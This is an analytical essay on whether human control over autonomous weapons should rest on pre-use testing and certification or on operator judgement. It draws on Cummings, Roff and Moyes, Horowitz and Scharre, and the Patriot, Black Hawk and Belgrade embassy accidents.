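# Weapon testing and certification versus operator control as the means of human control

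## What human control, testing and certification mean

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces already field a few such weapons. Most governments that have spoken on the subject say that people must keep control over them, but they agree much less on how. One school wants to secure control before anyone uses the weapon, by testing it rigorously and certifying it only for uses the tests support, because an operator with only seconds to react has little control. The other school holds that no test can replace the judgement of the people who decide on an attack and carry it out.

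### The decisions behind one strike

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a loitering munition. This is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives into it. Harpy attacks air-defence radars. *HARPY* (2025), an IAI sales brochure, describes a "fully autonomous", "fire and forget" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks them. IAI also advertises that a force can launch it without knowing beforehand where the target is. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis, it can stay over an area for up to nine hours. This long search distinguishes Harpy from an ordinary homing missile. According to the think tank Brookings, a person directs such a missile, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target. Bode and Watts (2023), who study loitering munitions, report that Harpy is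 widely considered an autonomous weapon system.

So nobody picks the particular radar that a Harpy destroys, but people spend years settling most of what will happen. Engineers decide which radio signals the seeker will treat as an enemy radar, and what the aircraft does if it finds none. Testers then fly the weapon and run it in simulation. Testing and evaluation covers these trials and the judgement of what the results show. It includes verification, which checks whether the builders followed the specification, and validation, which checks whether the system does what its users need. A seeker that picks out every signal on its list passes verification, but the weapon fails validation if the list also fits a civilian air-traffic radar.

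Before the weapon enters service, the state that wants it should also carry out a legal review, which examines whether international law prohibits a new weapon in some or all circumstances (a treaty duty for most states). Certification is a separate, formal decision by a named authority, based on stated evidence, that a system is fit for a defined use. The defined use ties the certificate to the weapon's operating conditions, meaning the environment, targets, opponents and duration for which the force tested and approved it. A certificate for use against air-defence sites in open desert would give a commander little evidence that the weapon is fit for use in a port full of ships' radars.

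The commander is the person who decides that a force will use the weapon, and where, when and against what. With Harpy, the commander chooses only an area and a class of target, because the order can be given before anyone knows where the radar is. The operator is the person who activates the weapon, supervises it or can stop it during its use. With Harpy, the operator's role largely ends at launch.

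By contrast, IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), the brochure for a smaller sister weapon, lists "abort and re-attack capabilities". Janes, the defence publisher, quoted the company's assurance that operators keep control until the last moment and can call off the attack at any stage. IAI builds both weapons, and both can home on radars. Long before any operator uses the weapon, then, designers and buyers decide whether an operator will be able to supervise the strike, and the operator cannot reverse that decision. This complicates the debate between the two schools, because part of what people call operator control must be designed into the weapon and can be confirmed only by testing.

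A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that nobody should have attacked, such as the navigation radar of a hospital ship. The engineers may be at fault for drawing the signal list too broadly, the testers for never trying the seeker near shipping, or the commander for sending a sound weapon to the wrong stretch of coast.

An autonomous weapon system is defined by what it can do, which makes some weapons hard to classify. Bode and Watts give the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya appeared to describe it as having attacked militias there without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions, but it had earlier advertised the weapon as having both autonomous and manual modes. Most makers of loitering munitions say that an operator must authorise each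 strike, and Bode and Watts accept that forces do not appear to be using these weapons autonomously at present. But an unused autonomous mode is still a capability, and a force under pressure could switch it on. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about the Harpy brochure. Much of the public information on such weapons comes from the firms that sell them, and a firm may have commercial reasons to emphasise autonomy to one audience and downplay it to another. Diplomats in Geneva have been debating their own definition.

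### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came partly out of a dispute about testing. In a 2011 doctrine note on uncrewed aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human. This would be lawful, the ministry wrote, if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. It acknowledged that distinguishing civilians from combatants and weighing civilian harm against military advantage call for sophisticated judgement, and that the "software testing and certification" would be slow and extremely expensive. But it treated these difficulties as technical problems that better machines might one day solve. In March 2013 a minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons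 would always be under human control.

The British campaign group Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), set the two statements side by side and argued that they did not fit. Its objection to the doctrine note went deeper than cost. The rules of war, in the group's view, ask for moral judgement from people who are free to obey or disobey, and the law draws its force from their repeated choice to obey. To hand that judgement to a machine would change the nature of the law, however well the software had done in trials. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and set three minimum requirements:

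- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why the system has suggested a given object as a target, of the aims of the mission and of the weapon's likely effects there.
- Action: a human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

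Launching a Harpy easily meets the demand for action, but the demand for information is harder to meet. The commander may know the area and the class of target well without knowing which radar the weapon will find or what stands next to it. The group allowed that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about target and context. The 2013 paper leaves open how many attacks a nine-hour search contains.

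The phrase spread quickly, but often without its last three words. As early as 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were leaving out "over individual attacks", so that the phrase might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. The meaning chosen affects how much testing can contribute. If control applies to the weapon system, design and certification can provide most of it. Control over an individual attack requires someone to know something about that attack, and a test carried out two years earlier cannot provide that information.

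The group's name causes confusion because it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty article on legal review. The group became known for insisting on control during attacks, but states carry out legal review before them. The confusion appears in print in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), where the legal scholar Masoud Zamani traces the phrase to the 2013 paper and reads it as an echo of the treaty article, without mentioning that a group of that name wrote the paper. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The group does not think legal review is enough. In a briefing for diplomats, Article 36 (2016) argued that national reviews leave the decision to the same states that are thinking of acquiring the weapon, and that those states have no duty to show anyone the result.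 It is safest to use "Article 36" for the group and "legal review" for the treaty procedure.

### Two attempts to give the phrase content

Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, a founder of Article 36, tried to say what "meaningful human control" requires. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise implies that a human operator may contribute nothing, which is also the starting point of those who would rather rely on testing.

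Roff and Moyes use these premises to develop four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. These elements apply before, during and after the use of force. Testing clearly belongs to the first element. But Roff and Moyes argue that good technology can't secure control by itself, because a weapon's predictability depends on its setting. The same weapon becomes harder to predict as its surroundings grow more complex, its search area wider and its flight longer. A commander therefore needs to understand the setting as well as the weapon to predict what it will do. This means that someone at the tactical level must judge each attack, and a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough.

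Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre came at the question from the other end. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how people control the weapons they already have, and refused to accept any definition that ordinary warfare has never met. Campaigners from another group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that nobody has had full awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back either. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries operate defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles without a human approving each shot. Horowitz and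 Scharre count all of this as human control, and they find three components in it:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it effectively.

The third component makes testing part of human control rather than an alternative to it. It also explains how a "fire and forget" weapon can count as being under human control. Its operator cannot recall it, but a trained operator can decide when not to fire by using knowledge, gained mostly from tests, of how the weapon behaves in a given environment and where it fails.

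Horowitz and Scharre call all three components essential, so even a superb test record does not make up for an uninformed decision. *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), which their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presented to diplomats in Geneva, describes the components as an account of control over weapons that are not autonomous. A survey of existing practice cannot settle whether the same list is sufficient for a weapon that searches for hours and selects its own targets.

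### Three claims behind "testing should take priority"

The engineer Mary Cummings has proposed that states rely more on certification than on operator control. An argument that testing should take priority may be about money, about replacing operator control or about law, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

The modest claim, about funding, is that armed forces should put more money and effort into testing than they do now. It depends only on the assumption that more testing would prevent more wrongful engagements than the same sum spent elsewhere. It is compatible with operator control, and anyone who accepts Horowitz and Scharre's third component can agree with it.

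The claim about replacement is that a weapon with a good enough test record needs no operator to approve or supervise its attacks. This is much harder to establish, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a weapon chooses a wrongful target in 4 of every 100 attacks, and its operator stops half of those choices. The share of wrongful choices that an operator stops is the veto rate, here 50 percent, and 2 wrongful engagements remain. A better test programme then finds faults, engineers fix them, and the weapon's wrongful choices fall from 4 to 2. If the force keeps the operator, who still stops half, 1 wrongful engagement remains. If it removes the operator because of the new tests, 2 remain, the same number as before the test programme improved.

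The example assumes that the operator stays equally alert as mistakes become rarer, which may well be false. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could lower the veto rate. If the veto rate is zero, the operator prevents nothing, and removing them makes no difference on this measure. So the claim about replacement depends as much on how operators behave as on test results, and on whether the rate of 2 in 100 measured on the range holds in war.

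The legal claim is that test results and certificates should count for more when lawyers judge an attack. In its strong version, commanders who use a certified weapon within its operating conditions have met their legal obligations. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires precautions in attack. These are duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Roff and Moyes read these duties as falling on the people who plan or decide each attack. If they are right, a certificate can inform those people's judgement but cannot fulfil their duty for them. Zamani leans partly the other way. He argues that human control works better as a framework of regular legal reviews and design standards than as a battlefield test, which may not work in real combat. His argument gives the work done before use a larger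 place in the law, but he does not argue that a certificate excuses commanders who ignore what they can see during an attack.

One can consistently accept the claim about money and reject the other two. For example, a naval officer may want to double the test budget for a ship's automatic anti-missile gun because her operators have to know when the gun misreads its radar, so that they can switch it off in time. The tests then make the operators more useful, so she has no reason to remove them. She can also believe that the gun's certificate doesn't settle whether it was lawful to switch the gun on under a civilian air route, because that depends on what the captain knew about the traffic that day.

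## The argument for putting certification first

Mary Cummings flew fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society, she drew on both careers to argue that "meaningful human control" is ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". States should demand "meaningful human certification" instead, she wrote, which means proof before use that an autonomous weapon will attack the right things. She does not number her premises, but the argument needs five:

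1. Operators under time pressure exercise little real control over an attack.
2. People make the decisions that matter earlier, when they choose the target and design the weapon.
3. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people would save lives.
4. Tests can show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes.
5. A smaller role for the operator costs nothing essential.

If operators control little and the important decisions come earlier, armed forces have good reason to put more effort into choosing targets and testing weapons, but not yet to remove the operator. To justify removing the operator, Cummings also has to show that a weapon can do better without one, that tests can prove it, and that the operator contributes nothing else of value. She says little about the last point. She treats the question as one of "role allocation", the engineer's term for dividing tasks between people and machines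 according to what each does well. On that approach, operators are worth having only if they reduce mistakes. Many of her opponents would reject this because they think that law or morality requires a person's judgement whatever the error rate.

Cummings's doubts about operators start with what "control" could mean in practice. If it means that a person launches the weapon, that person may be 4,000 miles away, and she finds it hard to call this meaningful control. If it means that a person watches the weapon until impact and can abort, that person has to take in a great deal within seconds, and she cites research in which people under that pressure overlooked relevant facts. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, which is why forces let defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome fire on their own. Drone crews are safe from attack but still suffer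 from overload and bias. Long quiet stretches also cause problems. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings described a four-hour driving simulation in which people's brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes.

Cummings bases her view of the earlier decisions on planned strikes on buildings. A team of analysts picks the target days or weeks ahead, a senior official approves it after consulting lawyers, and the pilot carries the bomb to the point of release. The pilot can call off the attack if civilians appear, but has to look for them while flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. Cummings concludes that the most meaningful human control over such strikes probably comes when the senior official gives final approval.

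### Certifying the target and certifying the weapon

Cummings splits certification into two layers. In the strategic layer, a decision maker, usually a senior one, determines that a target, such as a building or a person, is legitimate under the law of war, and under what conditions. In the design layer, someone must show that the weapon can recognise and engage that target "with better than human odds", and that it can adapt to changing conditions while keeping to the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire.

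Only the design layer is certification in the ordinary sense, since the strategic layer is a commander's decision about a target, renamed as certification. This makes the proposal less radical than it sounds, because people who defend meaningful human control also want a responsible person to judge the target before the attack. Cummings herself describes choosing targets and conditions in advance as the most meaningful form of human control over offensive weapons.

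The two layers fit together well when someone has chosen a particular building, but less well for Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that Cummings does not discuss. A commander who launches a Harpy approves an area and a class of radar, so most of the target identification moves into the design layer. For targets that move or turn up unexpectedly, Cummings would require proof that the weapon is significantly better than people in similar circumstances, both at identifying the target and at responding to events within the rules of engagement. She does not say what to do with a weapon that identifies radars better than a pilot but responds worse to unexpected events, such as an ambulance stopping beside the radar.

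Cummings would require both manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them to certify the weapon to international standards, which did not exist when she wrote, and to prove that it resists hacking. She would also end the indemnity that protects US manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

### The Black Hawks

Cummings's example of failure under pressure is a friendly-fire accident in northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The lead pilot had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Cummings writes that one government investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident, and she treats the accident as typical of attacks on moving targets that nobody has identified in advance.

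GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, gives a fuller account. The pilots picked up two helicopters on radar and, by their own statement, tried and failed to identify them electronically. They reported this twice to an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft. Its crew knew Black Hawks were in the area, but nobody told the pilots. Each pilot then flew a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The wingman could not positively identify them and did not tell the lead pilot.

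The accident supports Cummings's view that armed people make terrible mistakes, but it is weak evidence that these people lacked the time to avoid one. Officials of the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency. A command element aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the encounter, and standing orders required the pilots to report unknown aircraft to it. About a week earlier, the director of operations had repeated that order aloud because F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994), the controllers who knew about the helicopters would almost certainly have prevented the shootdown by telling their colleagues on the same aircraft.

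An autonomous fighter might not have done better either. The electronic check would still have failed, and the AWACS crew would still have been silent. The fighter would then have had to tell a Black Hawk from a Hind by sight, a kind of task that Cummings says machine vision cannot do reliably. Afterwards, the military mainly changed the information and procedures. Among hundreds of corrections, it put Black Hawk flight times on the daily orders for aircrew. These changes do support her premise that the earlier decisions matter.

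The case also shows that "better than humans in similar circumstances" is ambiguous. In an invented example, pilots who follow procedure misidentify 2 aircraft in 100, hurried and badly briefed pilots misidentify 10, and a new weapon misidentifies 5. If testers use the hurried pilots as the benchmark, the weapon passes, but a force could then make its weapon look good by neglecting its crews. If they use the careful pilots, they may reject a weapon that would have saved lives in real wartime conditions. Cummings's wording suggests that the benchmark is pilots under real conditions, but she does not settle the question.

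### The embassy

The other accident involved a fixed target, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US Air Force bombed on 7 May 1999 during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The bombing killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people. The weapon was a satellite-guided bomb, and the coordinates were wrong. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, delivered to a committee of the House of Representatives, CIA director George Tenet (1999) traced the error back to the nomination of the target.

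The CIA wanted to strike the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, and had its street address but not its position. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which marked the building. He then estimated its position using an approximate land-navigation method taught to soldiers. The position he arrived at was that of the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters (Cummings gives 500 yards). Officials reviewed the nomination at three CIA meetings without asking how he had found the building. Military reviewers then checked for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites nearby, but their databases still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address, some four miles away. They also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database into which an analyst had entered the same coordinates, a check that Tenet called circular.

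Cummings uses the case to show that by the time a pilot arrives, others have already made the decision that matters. She is right about this, since satellite pictures showed no flags or seals on the building and a pilot at night would hardly have spotted the mistake. But the case is equally strong evidence against trusting the earlier stage. The people who approved the target had weeks, several layers of review and no enemy shooting at them. By her argument, people should decide well under these conditions, yet every reviewer accepted the first officer's mistake as fact.

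She could answer that the procedure was bad and that stricter certification of targets would have caught the error. This is partly right. The CIA did not normally assemble target packages on its own and had no guidelines for doing so, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that this was the only target it selected in the campaign. Tenet also said that the allies struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors. But a stricter procedure would have relied on the same databases, and he told the committee that nobody can keep databases current for every city in the world.

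An intelligence officer's doubts nearly stopped the strike. He heard by chance that the building had been nominated and remembered that the headquarters stood a block away. Three days before the attack, he telephoned the military task force in Naples. On the afternoon of 7 May he learned that the building was on that night's list, called again, and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The people he spoke to understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. He was neither the operator nor one of the approvers, and his doubts could have saved the embassy only if someone could still cancel the attack and understood why they should. A force that relies on approval in advance and then uses a weapon it cannot recall gives up the chance to act on such late doubts.

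Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes when they approve targets, but says that the line of accountability there is "quite clear". Tenet's testimony makes this doubtful. He accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, but also said that no single organisation or individual had caused it. China rejected the explanation altogether, responding at first that American weapons were too good for the bombing to have been an accident. A reliable weapon can therefore make a mistaken choice of target look deliberate.

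### The Tomahawk

Cummings's example of a success is the Tomahawk cruise missile. She writes that it can strike a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a metre, and that it navigates by comparing images with a stored digital map of the scene. This is a reliable form of computer vision that involves no machine learning. There is also no pilot to get tired or be shot down. Cummings therefore considers it better to send a Tomahawk than a pilot against a legitimate fixed target, although each missile costs about $1 million and the planning takes a lot of time and labour. She says such weapons go wrong only when a person enters the wrong data or picks the wrong target.

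Cummings gives no error rates for missiles or pilots, so readers have to take the comparison on her authority as a former pilot. The comparison is plausible for fixed buildings. The larger problem is that an autonomous weapon system, as usually defined, selects its own targets, and a Tomahawk flies to a building chosen by planners. Cummings calls it a "hybrid automated/autonomous technology" because she defines autonomy by how a machine copes with uncertainty. The Tomahawk is good evidence that machines can deliver a warhead more accurately than people, but it is almost no evidence about whether they can judge what should be attacked.

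After the embassy bombing in Belgrade, the chairman of the House committee asked whether smart bombs without good intelligence are really "dumb bombs". A Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have destroyed the same embassy. Accurate weapons save lives only if someone has chosen the right target, and testing the missile cannot show whether they have.

### Where Cummings keeps people in charge

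Cummings does not claim that certification is possible yet for most targets. Weapons that hunt moving or unexpected targets would depend on machine learning to interpret camera images, and she calls such vision "deeply flawed". Her article presents an experiment in which researchers showed a vision system simulated pictures of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine, first in normal poses and then in odd ones, such as a bus on its side. The system misidentified the vehicles in the odd poses. Overturned vehicles are far more common on a battlefield than on ordinary roads. The US military had worked on automatic target recognition for 20 years or more, and its systems still raised too many false alarms.

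She also admits that engineers do not know how to test these systems, because they cannot predict when a vision algorithm will misidentify something. By her own account, then, tests cannot yet show that a weapon is better than people for most of the targets in a war. Until that changes, she wants people to keep finding targets, and she calls human control in current operations critical. Her argument for replacing the operator applies today only to fixed, well-mapped targets, which she says are a small percentage of the total. For the rest, she argues that forces will have an obligation to use a weapon if it ever proves superior to people in changing settings.

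Operators are bad at judging moving targets under pressure, and machines are worse. In 2019 Cummings proposed keeping the operators and improving the machines. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) asks governments to keep generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, out of the control of any weapon, because she thinks neither certification nor operator control works for it. Such systems hallucinate, meaning that they produce false output with no sign that anything is wrong, and nobody can predict when. Operators could not catch the errors in time, because a flood of false information overloads people and encourages automation bias. She wants the prohibition to last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to realistic test sites.

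Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4, released in 2023, completed only about 12 percent of planning tasks without substantial human help. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so those scores are weak evidence about current systems. Her point about unpredictability does not depend on them, because a model that rarely errs can still err without warning. Her view had not softened by September 2026, when she told Physics Today that there had "never been a worse idea" than putting large language models in control of weapons.

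In the 2025 paper, she argues that operators' failings do not justify fielding an untested weapon, and that a force that can neither supervise a weapon nor certify it should do without it. Her position is stricter than many arguments for autonomy, which conclude that machines are needed just because people are slow.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, returned to the general case in February of that year. She repeated her call for "meaningful human certification", again because weapons move too fast for people to oversee. But she based it on crash reports from self-driving cars in California in 2023, and these cut both ways. She attributes 50 percent of the crashes to possible false detections, where a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and the driver behind runs into it. Another 33 percent followed unexpected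 actions by other road users. The industry had anticipated neither problem and discovered both on public roads. (The 50 percent is uncertain, since she infers false detections from rear-end collisions, which also make up about 30 percent of crashes among human drivers.)

From this, Cummings concludes that simulation is not enough and that states must pay for physical test ranges. Judging by the same record, even a well-funded test programme may miss the most common failures until the system is in real use, which for a weapon means combat. Cummings seems aware of this problem. Her conclusion calls for "meaningful human oversight and certification", soon after she says that people cannot oversee such weapons at speed. She may mean oversight at slower stages, such as planning, but she does not explain.

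### Control written in advance

Cummings concedes that certification moves control away from the operator. Some of her allies deny that a weapon acting on its own escapes human control. The legal scholar Tim McFarland (2018), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that people wrote. Unless it malfunctions, those instructions determine when it will attack and how it will respond to changes around it. On this view, a commander who sends such a weapon is choosing between a decision someone makes during the attack and a decision process that people defined earlier and stored in software, not handing the decision to a machine.

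For McFarland, meaningful human control means using whatever measures, "whether human or technical", will keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent. This will only sometimes require a person who can intervene. He sets aside arguments from human dignity or public conscience, but says that if they are persuasive, states should adopt a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement and not confuse it with control.

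McFarland's argument works well for Harpy's list of radar signals. An engineer put each signal on the list, so the weapon does what that engineer intended when it dives at a matching radar. The argument works less well for software that learns from examples. The people who trained a vision system wrote the training process, but they did not intend the system to mistake an overturned bus for something else and could not have predicted that it would. Control depends largely on that kind of knowledge. A reader of the blog raised a similar objection. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what a weapon can learn and verify the limits, but he left open whether each newly learned behaviour would need its own legal review. He also says that forces should use autonomous systems only as far as someone can show that they respect the constraints. His argument thus depends on the premise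 that tests can show how such a weapon will behave, which Cummings concedes is unproven.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) describes a related idea that puts more weight on the commander than on the programmer. It suggests that commanders could keep responsibility by giving instructions, called "advance control directives", before the weapon acts.

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, considers everyone who shapes the weapon, including its operator. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests its operator's permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The public then debates whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco thinks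 this is the wrong question, because developers built the drone and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas.

Her example supports the premise about early decisions. The drone's designer made it treat an unanswered request as permission, and a different designer could have made it hold fire. Trabucco points out that even the wording on the screen matters. An operator who reads that a target is 95 percent likely to be hostile may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not. Testers can find such effects before anyone dies. But she does not put certification first. She says explicitly that control does not lie in any single stage, and that even all the stages together do not automatically amount to meaningful control. In her story the operator's 15 seconds still matter, since a prompt refusal might have saved six people.

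### Roff's reply

Heather Roff, who worked out the four elements of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes, also objects to the idea of control that Cummings attacks. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that the concept refers to the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force, and never meant physical control over a weapon. Like Horowitz and Scharre, she points out that nobody has ever had complete control over a weapon after releasing it. Requiring a person to press a button for every shot can even do harm if it leads a force to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate system just because "there was a human somewhere".

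If Roff is right, the choice between control and certification is partly a false one. In their 2016 paper, she and Moyes already called for predictable and reliable technology, and only tests can establish those qualities. Cummings's senior decision maker, who approves the target, would also fit within Roff's rules and processes. But Roff does not reduce meaningful human control to certification. She considers even a legal review narrower than meaningful human control, because it determines only whether forces can use the weapon lawfully. She also rejects any comparison between autonomous weapons and precision-guided munitions as a category mistake. In her view, a munition that reaches its target by satellite or terrain mapping is evidence about precision, not autonomy. She does not mention the Tomahawk, but her objection applies directly to Cummings's use of it.

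Some campaigners have held the view Cummings criticises, however. Article 36 asked in 2013 for a positive act by a human operator to start each attack, and others wanted a means of aborting it. Roff complains that many people in the debate still insist on physical control. Even with the misunderstanding cleared up, Cummings and Roff would not agree on everything. Both would probably accept a missile strike on a single, carefully chosen building, but they would disagree about a weapon that searches for hours. Cummings would let a force use it once tests had shown that it recognises targets and handles surprises significantly better than people do. Roff and Moyes also want someone at the tactical level to judge each attack, however good the test results are.

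## How well operators control weapons in practice

Air-defence crews are a good test of Cummings's first premise, that operators under time pressure have little control, because they have supervised highly automated weapons in combat for decades and official investigators have reconstructed their worst mistakes in detail.

The US Army's Patriot uses a radar and ground-launched interceptor missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computers classify each object that the radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, show the results to the operators as icons on a screen. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, describes two modes. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The operator can abort the interceptor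 in flight in both modes, so in principle a person always has a veto.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars as Harpy does, was coming straight at them. They challenged it electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defence.

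The symbol was wrong because the criteria behind it were too loose. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent towards its own airfield met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The challenge also failed. It relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically answers a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could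 not see the wider air picture. (The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation. It means a battery working without its headquarters, not a weapon working without people.)

Patriot's computer had already counted the missing IFF reply when it classified the track as hostile, so the crew learned almost nothing new when they challenged the aircraft and got no reply. They were checking the classification against part of the evidence used to make it, although the hostile symbol and the missing reply seemed to be two pieces of evidence. Similarly, the reviewers of the Belgrade target had checked its coordinates against a copy of the same coordinates.

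The crew also had little reason to hesitate, because the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Yet the board found that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting a few seconds might have saved two lives.

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the crew that shot it down had followed procedures. The British board listed the same fault as only one of eight contributory factors. The board's account is more convincing, because a broken transponder explains why the Tornado did not answer but not why a crew would treat a silent aircraft on a landing approach as a missile.

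### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders tried to let people check a target again before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, it detected the F/A-18 instead of the missile the radar had reported.

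Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the published summary did not explain why. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the human factors, does offer a mechanism. In his account, the crews probably never saw a jet and may not have known they had hit one.

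With the standby rule, commanders added a human decision to an automated process, but the aircraft was still lost because the person who made the decision did not realise what the order would do. An observer counting human approvals would have recorded an improvement on the Tornado case.

### What the Army already knew

Warnings preceded both accidents. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. The members said they were puzzled that nobody had ever found enough support to fix it. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, and that a unit in Jordan had seen similar problems in the months before the war but nobody had alerted the other crews.

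Patriot had problems with false targets as early as the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a history of that war, describes how signals from radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars caused false targets. Soldiers hung makeshift shrouds on the backs of the radars, and engineers changed the software. Early in the war, Patriot's computers directed its fire and the soldiers had no part in the decision. False targets first set off a reaction on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the area. Units then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

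The Army did not retain that lesson. When it first fielded Patriot in 1984, according to Hawley, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode, because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. Success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the Army more confident, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the danger. Later operational tests produced incidents similar to the 2003 accidents. Testing had found some of the most important faults, but the Army did not correct them before going to war.

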